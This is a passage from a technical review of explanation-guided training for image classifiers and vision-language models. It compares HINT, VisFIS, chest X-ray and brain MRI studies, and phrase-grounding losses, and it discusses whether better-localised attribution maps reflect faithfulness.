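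They tested HINT and a related method, SCR. HINT trains a model's ranking of image regions to match a human ranking. SCR penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. They trained models using each method with human annotations, with the same annotations inverted so that irrelevant regions scored highest, and with random scores. The table gives percent accuracy on the test set.

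| Regions used for training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of region made no significant difference to accuracy, and for about 90% of the questions the two versions of a method were either both right or both wrong. The annotations did affect the maps. HINT's map had a rank correlation of 0.10 with human importance when trained on relevant regions and about zero when trained on irrelevant ones, but the better map did not make the model significantly more accurate.

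Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They argue that the extra loss disrupted what the model had memorised about common answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On a dataset without the shift, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. They then tried a loss that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. With this loss applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

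Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) present contrary evidence in *VisFIS*. Their method combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. They ran the random-region control on three datasets, each with a test set in which the usual answers had shifted. On CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues' synthetic scenes of geometric objects, accuracy on the shifted test set was 36.8% for the baseline, 43.8% for VisFIS and 33.3% for VisFIS with random regions. On the other two datasets, correct regions raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and random regions lowered it. HINT did not significantly improve on the best baseline without annotations in any of these tests, which is consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' findings.

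Ying and colleagues also asked when a plausible map goes with a correct answer. They sorted about four million predictions by how faithful the explanation was, using the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This supports the condition that Ross and colleagues attached to their method in 2017, although Ying and colleagues note that the relationship need not be causal. The model might produce both a right answer and a sensible map because it processes the question well.

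Their tests of the separate objectives show that better maps cannot be the whole reason VisFIS works. Aligning the map alone raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions by 4.8 points and raised plausibility from 28.8 to 37.2. Training on the relevant objects alone raised accuracy by 4.1 points, but plausibility fell to 16.3. The full method had the highest accuracy, but its plausibility was 22.7, below the baseline's. Accuracy on inputs with only the relevant objects does not reliably predict accuracy on shifted questions. Across models, the correlation between the two was 0.33, compared with 0.86 for ordinary test accuracy. Foreground preference includes a similar measurement, so it may have the same weakness.

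Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a flaw that affects both sides of the dispute. These models receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the image itself, and the detector often misses or misnames the relevant object. On GQA, a dataset of everyday photographs, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual annotation procedure is also imprecise. It marks any detected object that overlaps the right location, and more than half of the objects it marked as relevant were irrelevant.

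Reich and Schultz filled in the missing objects during training and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. The table shows percent accuracy on these questions after a shift in the usual answers.

| Method | Ordinary training inputs | Completed inputs, objects marked by position | Completed inputs, objects marked by position and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No region supervision | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
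| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Attention trained to match regions | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Only VisFIS helped with ordinary inputs, but all three methods helped with completed inputs, including supervising attention weights, which HINT's developers had found ineffective. More accurate marking added as much as another 2.4 points, so which regions the model learned to use did matter here, unlike in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment. Their null result may have occurred partly because even the "relevant" regions often did not contain the answer.

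### Why the results differ

Guidance has worked best where the mask separates the shortcut from the object. The background of a bird photograph, the coloured square and the box beside the crosses all lie outside the mask. A colour tint extends inside it, as do the differences between hospitals or X-ray views, which affect the whole image. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods cannot remove a confounding feature that also occurs inside the mask. In VQA-CP v2 the shortcut is not in the image, so training on a map of the image can discourage it only indirectly.

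However, spatial separation alone does not make the map losses effective. They did little against Dembinsky and colleagues' coloured square, the easiest shortcut to separate, compared with foreground-only training. A plausible reason is that these losses acted on gradients at the input. Rao and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 also failed to benefit from guidance at the input, but it improved considerably with guidance at the final layer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that penalising the gradient at a single input point may not reliably suppress shortcuts, since the explanation may no longer hold for images unlike the training data. Heo and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this argument.

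The loss formula seems to matter less. On the standard network's final layer, the Energy loss and $L_1$ reached nearly the same overall accuracy, and Invariance, which closely resembles the Energy loss, had only small effects on behaviour. The studies also report their results differently, which explains part of the apparent contrast between them. The 12.7-point gain on Waterbirds-100 is for one group of test images. The same B-cos network gained 2.5 points overall, close to the 1.6 points that Dembinsky and colleagues found for map losses.

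The choice of guidance weight cannot explain why Rao and colleagues found the larger effect, because their procedure was the strictest. They kept the weight fixed and used validation images that still contained the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues tuned the weight on validation images with the shortcut reversed, which favours guidance. Even so, the weight they selected for RRR in both X-ray tasks was 0.0001, the smallest they tried. This nearly switched the penalty off, so its poor results are weak evidence against it. Dembinsky and colleagues say in the main text that they selected the weight with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images, but in the appendix they describe tuning on validation data. If they did use the test images, their reported gains, including the 1.6 points, are somewhat too high.

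A developer who does not know the shortcut usually has no images in which it fails. Viviano and colleagues simulated this by giving the validation set the same pairing as the training set and fixing the weight at 1. On the heart task, GradMask still had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. On pneumonia, its AUC was 0.37, the same as without guidance, and ActDiff's fell to 0.33. They recommend validating on data from a different source, such as another hospital, where the background conditions are likely to differ even if nobody knows which of them the model uses.

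## Applied studies in medical imaging and phrase grounding

Hospitals rarely know which shortcut a classifier might use, so they often rely on its attribution map. If a classifier predicts an enlarged heart, a radiologist can look at the map to judge whether the prediction is based on the heart or on something else in the X-ray. The map misleads the radiologist if it marks the heart only because the classifier was rewarded in training for producing maps that do so.

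In phrase grounding, a user gives a system a photograph and a phrase such as "the left gray car", and the system marks the region that the phrase describes. The resulting map is the output the user wants, rather than an explanation of how the system found the car, so training on the map's location is ordinary supervised learning, much like training a classifier on labels.

*Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding* (2026) uses the pointing game to test how well a model finds the regions of chest X-rays described by words, phrases and sentences from radiology reports. In this task, the location is the model's answer rather than an explanation of a classification.

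### One map for each abnormality

In their October 2026 study, Faruqui and Dubey treat the explanation map as evidence. They use 15,000 chest X-rays from the VinDr-CXR collection, with radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities. They compare each abnormality's map only with the boxes for that abnormality, because an X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places. If a single mask covered all of them, training could reward the enlarged-heart map for marking fluid around the lungs.

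Their loss, described earlier, is the share of strong attribution that falls outside the boxes. It does not require the map to fill a box, because a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. Their main score, All-Saliency Precision or ASP, uses the whole map after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ASP} = \frac{\sum_p M_p \hat{A}_p}{\sum_p \hat{A}_p}$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the rescaled Grad-CAM map and $M$ is the mask. If the map's lowest value is zero, ASP equals the EPG. A second score, Top-Saliency Precision, leaves out values below 0.5. This second score equals one minus the training loss, apart from a difference in resolution.

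Faruqui and Dubey trained the convolutional network EfficientNet-B1 and three transformers, each with eleven guidance weights from 0 to 1. Micro-F1 is the F1 score for all the yes-or-no decisions pooled.

| Network | ASP, weight 0 | ASP, weight 0.1 | ASP, weight 1 | Highest ASP | Micro-F1, weight 0 | Micro-F1, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
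| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The smallest nonzero weight produced between 74% and 85% of each network's largest gain in ASP. Larger weights added little, and ViT-B/32 had a lower ASP at weight 1 than at 0.1. Its precision also dropped from 0.675 to 0.561, so it produced more false positives.

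The effect on classification was small and mixed. Mean average precision rose by 0.034 to 0.069 in three networks and fell by 0.004 in ViT-B/32. Faruqui and Dubey trained each model only once, and Micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 among the guided versions of each network, so most of the changes in the table could be due to chance.

ASP may have risen steeply because the boxes contained good evidence that the networks had not been using, and a little guidance was enough to make them use it. Alternatively, training may have improved the maps without changing much else, as with the two waterbird formulas. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it used Grad-CAM for both training and evaluation. It also did not test whether the predictions depended less on the area outside the boxes, or whether the guided networks did better on X-rays from another hospital. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge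 that higher scores do not establish causal faithfulness.

Some of the remaining errors also show how hard the maps are to interpret. Faruqui and Dubey added black borders to make the X-rays square, and Swin-B's map for an enlarged heart sometimes marked the border, where no anatomy is visible. The network may have used the shape of the original image as a cue, or its late layers may have used the border cells to store information from other parts of the image. Other errors come from the score, ASP. When a box is much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM map, ASP is close to zero even if the map marks the right structure.

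### Seven versions of one penalty

The same two researchers had studied the design of the loss in May 2026, in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*. They used VinDr-CXR for seven separate tasks, each with one disease to detect, and trained a DenseNet-121 for each. The loss first sets the strongest pixels of the map to 1 and all others to 0, giving a binary map $H^+$, and then computes the share of those pixels outside the boxes:

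$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p H^+_p M_p}{\sum_p H^+_p}$$

As written, this formula cannot guide training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of a thresholded IoU. The software may have kept the original pixel values above the threshold, as the October loss does.

Faruqui and Dubey compared seven versions of the loss, which differ in the output that Grad-CAM explains. One uses only the logit for the disease. Three use the difference between the two logits, $z_1 - z_0$, its absolute value or its square. The other three do the same with the two probabilities. The logit versions produced more precise maps than the probability versions, and the squared difference gave the most consistent results. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that logits provide better gradients because probabilities level off near 0 and 1.

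However, the two kinds of difference are closely related:

$$p_1 - p_0 = \tanh\left(\frac{z_1 - z_0}{2}\right)$$

The gradient of the probability difference is therefore the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a single positive number for each image. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes that number. The same is true of the squares and absolute values when the network favours the disease, so in exact arithmetic all six versions then have the same map and loss. Differences can arise when the network favours the wrong answer, or when a probability is so close to 0 or 1 that rounding destroys its gradient. They could also be due to chance, since there was only one model for each combination of disease, loss and weight.

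As the guidance weight rose from 0.25 to 1, ASP increased, with a larger share of the total attribution inside the boxes. Top-Saliency Precision fell, as did coverage, the share of boxes in which strong attribution fills at least 1% of the area. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more between tasks.

The paper describes these improvements as "spatial faithfulness", but all three scores measure only the map's position. Neither this study nor the one from October tested whether the classifier relied on the region the map highlighted. This matters for X-rays in particular, because in Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, the network with the best maps did no better than guessing once the shortcut was reversed.

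### Brain tumours and a loss without masks

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues measured both the position of the explanation map and its effect on the output. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They used radiologists' outlines of the tumours only for evaluation.

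Their extra loss rewards consistency. If training flips or crops an image, the new map should match the old map after the same flip or crop. With $A(X)$ for the Grad-CAM map and $T_i$ for the change applied to image $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i A(X_i),\, A(T_i X_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i A(X_i),\, A(T_j X_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all images in the training batch. The loss is low if the two maps of the same image resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. It would be just as low for maps that consistently follow a piece of the skull as for maps that follow the tumour.

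The next table gives averages over five data splits, each of which keeps all the images from a patient in the same part. Region removal divides the image into 70 regions and removes them in order of attribution. A high score means the class probability falls quickly.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
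| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose by more than they typically varied between splits. In the faithfulness tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same, although the changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between splits. The maps therefore moved towards the tumours, but the results show no consistent gain or loss in faithfulness. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

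The ordinary network identified 94.87% of pituitary tumours, although only 3.21% of the attribution lay on the tumour. Yet these maps scored better on deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91) than the maps for any other tumour type. They may have correctly marked evidence outside the tumour. Alternatively, the network may have tended to classify any badly damaged image as another type. Removing almost anything would then lower the probability of a pituitary tumour and produce the same scores. These maps had their worst score on insertion, 0.43, which would also fit the second explanation.

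Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from information other than the tumour itself, including the surrounding anatomy and the way the images were selected. A network can therefore classify these images accurately without relying mainly on the tumour, and moving its explanation map onto the tumour could make the explanation less accurate.

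The study shows that localisation can improve without a matching improvement in faithfulness. Because its training used no masks, it does not show how a localisation loss affects a network. Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments with planted shortcuts provide more direct evidence about localisation losses.

### When the location is the answer

Phrase grounding uses the map to locate a phrase in an image, and the map need not explain anything. In *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations*, Yang and colleagues used their margin loss to train ALBEF, a model that matches images with text. They tested it with the pointing game, which checks whether the peak of the map falls inside the correct box. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, it did so for 86.59% of phrases, up from 79.14% before this training. The part of the loss that compares the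 two peaks was almost as effective alone, as one would expect, since the pointing game tests only the peak. *Learning from Synthetic Data for Visual Grounding* (2024) applied the loss to another model, METER, and found an improvement of 11.24% in the pointing game.

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. That is difficult here because the pointing game measures almost exactly what the user wants, which is for the peak to fall on the right object in new photographs, whatever evidence the system used. The usual risks of supervised learning remain, such as learning to point at the centre or failing on unfamiliar images.

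Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, left the image-text model CLIP unchanged and trained a small network to turn its internal features and an existing attribution map into a better map. On photographs of people from the dataset used for training, pointing accuracy rose from 0.552 for the existing map to 0.855. CLIP's own image-text matching did not change, so the entire gain came from the added network. The new map is much better for finding people, but its higher accuracy is not evidence that it better explains how CLIP matches images with text.

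The gain did not appear on every dataset. The trained map scored lower than the existing one on Flickr30k (0.764 against 0.820) and on PhraseCut, another dataset of phrases and regions (0.512 against 0.586). The pointing game excludes phrases that describe nothing in the photograph. An ordinary map still has a peak for these phrases, so the user may get a location for an object that isn't there. Nautiyal and colleagues therefore trained their network to signal when it has little evidence. With a threshold chosen on validation data, it rejected about two-thirds of the phrases without a matching object and kept at least 86% of the others.

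A more recent successor to Yang and colleagues' approach trains a large vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, use the fact that such a model represents each small patch of the image as a vector, just as it does each piece of text. The model also has a vector $U_t$ for every word it can produce. If $h_p$ is the vector for patch $p$ in the last layer, the map for the word $t$ is

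$$R_p = \cos(U_t, h_p)$$

Their loss reduces the angle between the two vectors for patches on the object and increases it for the others. Call the angle $\theta_p$, the set of patches on the object $M$ and the number of all patches $n$. With a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, the loss is

$$g_p = \frac{\cos m - \cos(\theta_p + m)}{1 + \cos m}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} g_p + \frac{1}{n - |M|} \sum_{p \notin M} (1 - g_p)$$

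The margin keeps the gradient from vanishing once the vectors are nearly aligned. Unlike Faruqui and Dubey's, this loss rewards a map that covers the whole object, which makes sense when the user wants an outline.

The table shows results for the model Qwen2.5-VL on RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that refer to particular objects. Map overlap is the IoU of the thresholded map. In a separate test, the model writes a box's coordinates as text, and an answer is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

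| Training | Map overlap (%) | Correct written boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.2 | 90.05 |
| Further training on text answers | 66.8 | 90.60 |
| The same, with the angular loss | 73.4 | 91.80 |

The middle row is the control that the VOC and COCO benchmark lacked. Further training alone hardly improved the map, so the additional 6.6 points came from the angular loss. Overlap also rose from 33.5% to 51.6% on ImageNet classes without a counterpart among the training categories.

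The written boxes improved by 1.2 points over the control, much less than the map did. The model could already output the locations of most objects, even though its map was less precise. Other recent systems are trained to return locations directly. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports F1 scores of 90.44% and 91.03% for pointing to objects described by phrases on the two parts of RefCOCOg, a related dataset. Users who only need a location therefore don't need an attribution map.

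### When a trained map becomes an explanation again

Metric gaming becomes a concern again if a developer trains a map to mark the right object and then presents it as an explanation of the model's answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) come close to this in their earlier paper, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*. Their map shows the probability that each patch's vector would give to a word such as "cat", and their loss raises this probability inside the box and lowers it outside. They describe the resulting map as "a more faithful patch-level explanation" of which regions the model associates with the word.

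This is right in a narrow sense, because the map is an exact readout of the patch vectors, and training has changed those vectors so that the ones on the cat point towards the word "cat". But a user who asks why the model gave its answer needs to know what that answer depended on. Both papers apply the loss to the last layer, and the later paper notes that the patch vectors in this layer play no part in predicting the next word, so the map shows vectors that the answer does not depend on. Training them can still affect the answer, because the same weights process patches and text and the loss also changes earlier layers, but a better map does not show how much the answer has changed.

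In the later paper, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also tested the model's output. They selected the patches with the highest map values, as many as the object covered, and replaced them with an average patch. The share of written boxes that were correct fell from 91.8% to 77.4%. It fell only to 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random patches, so the map identifies patches that matter for the answer.

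This is more than either chest X-ray study tested, but it does not show that training made the map more faithful. A model that has to locate a car will usually do worse when the car is hidden, so any map that highlights the car should pass the test, even one from a separate system with no access to the model. Repeating the test with the original model and its own map would show whether the angular loss had strengthened the connection between map and answer. The test would be more informative in diagnosis, because a classifier can often identify a disease without using the region the radiologist marked.
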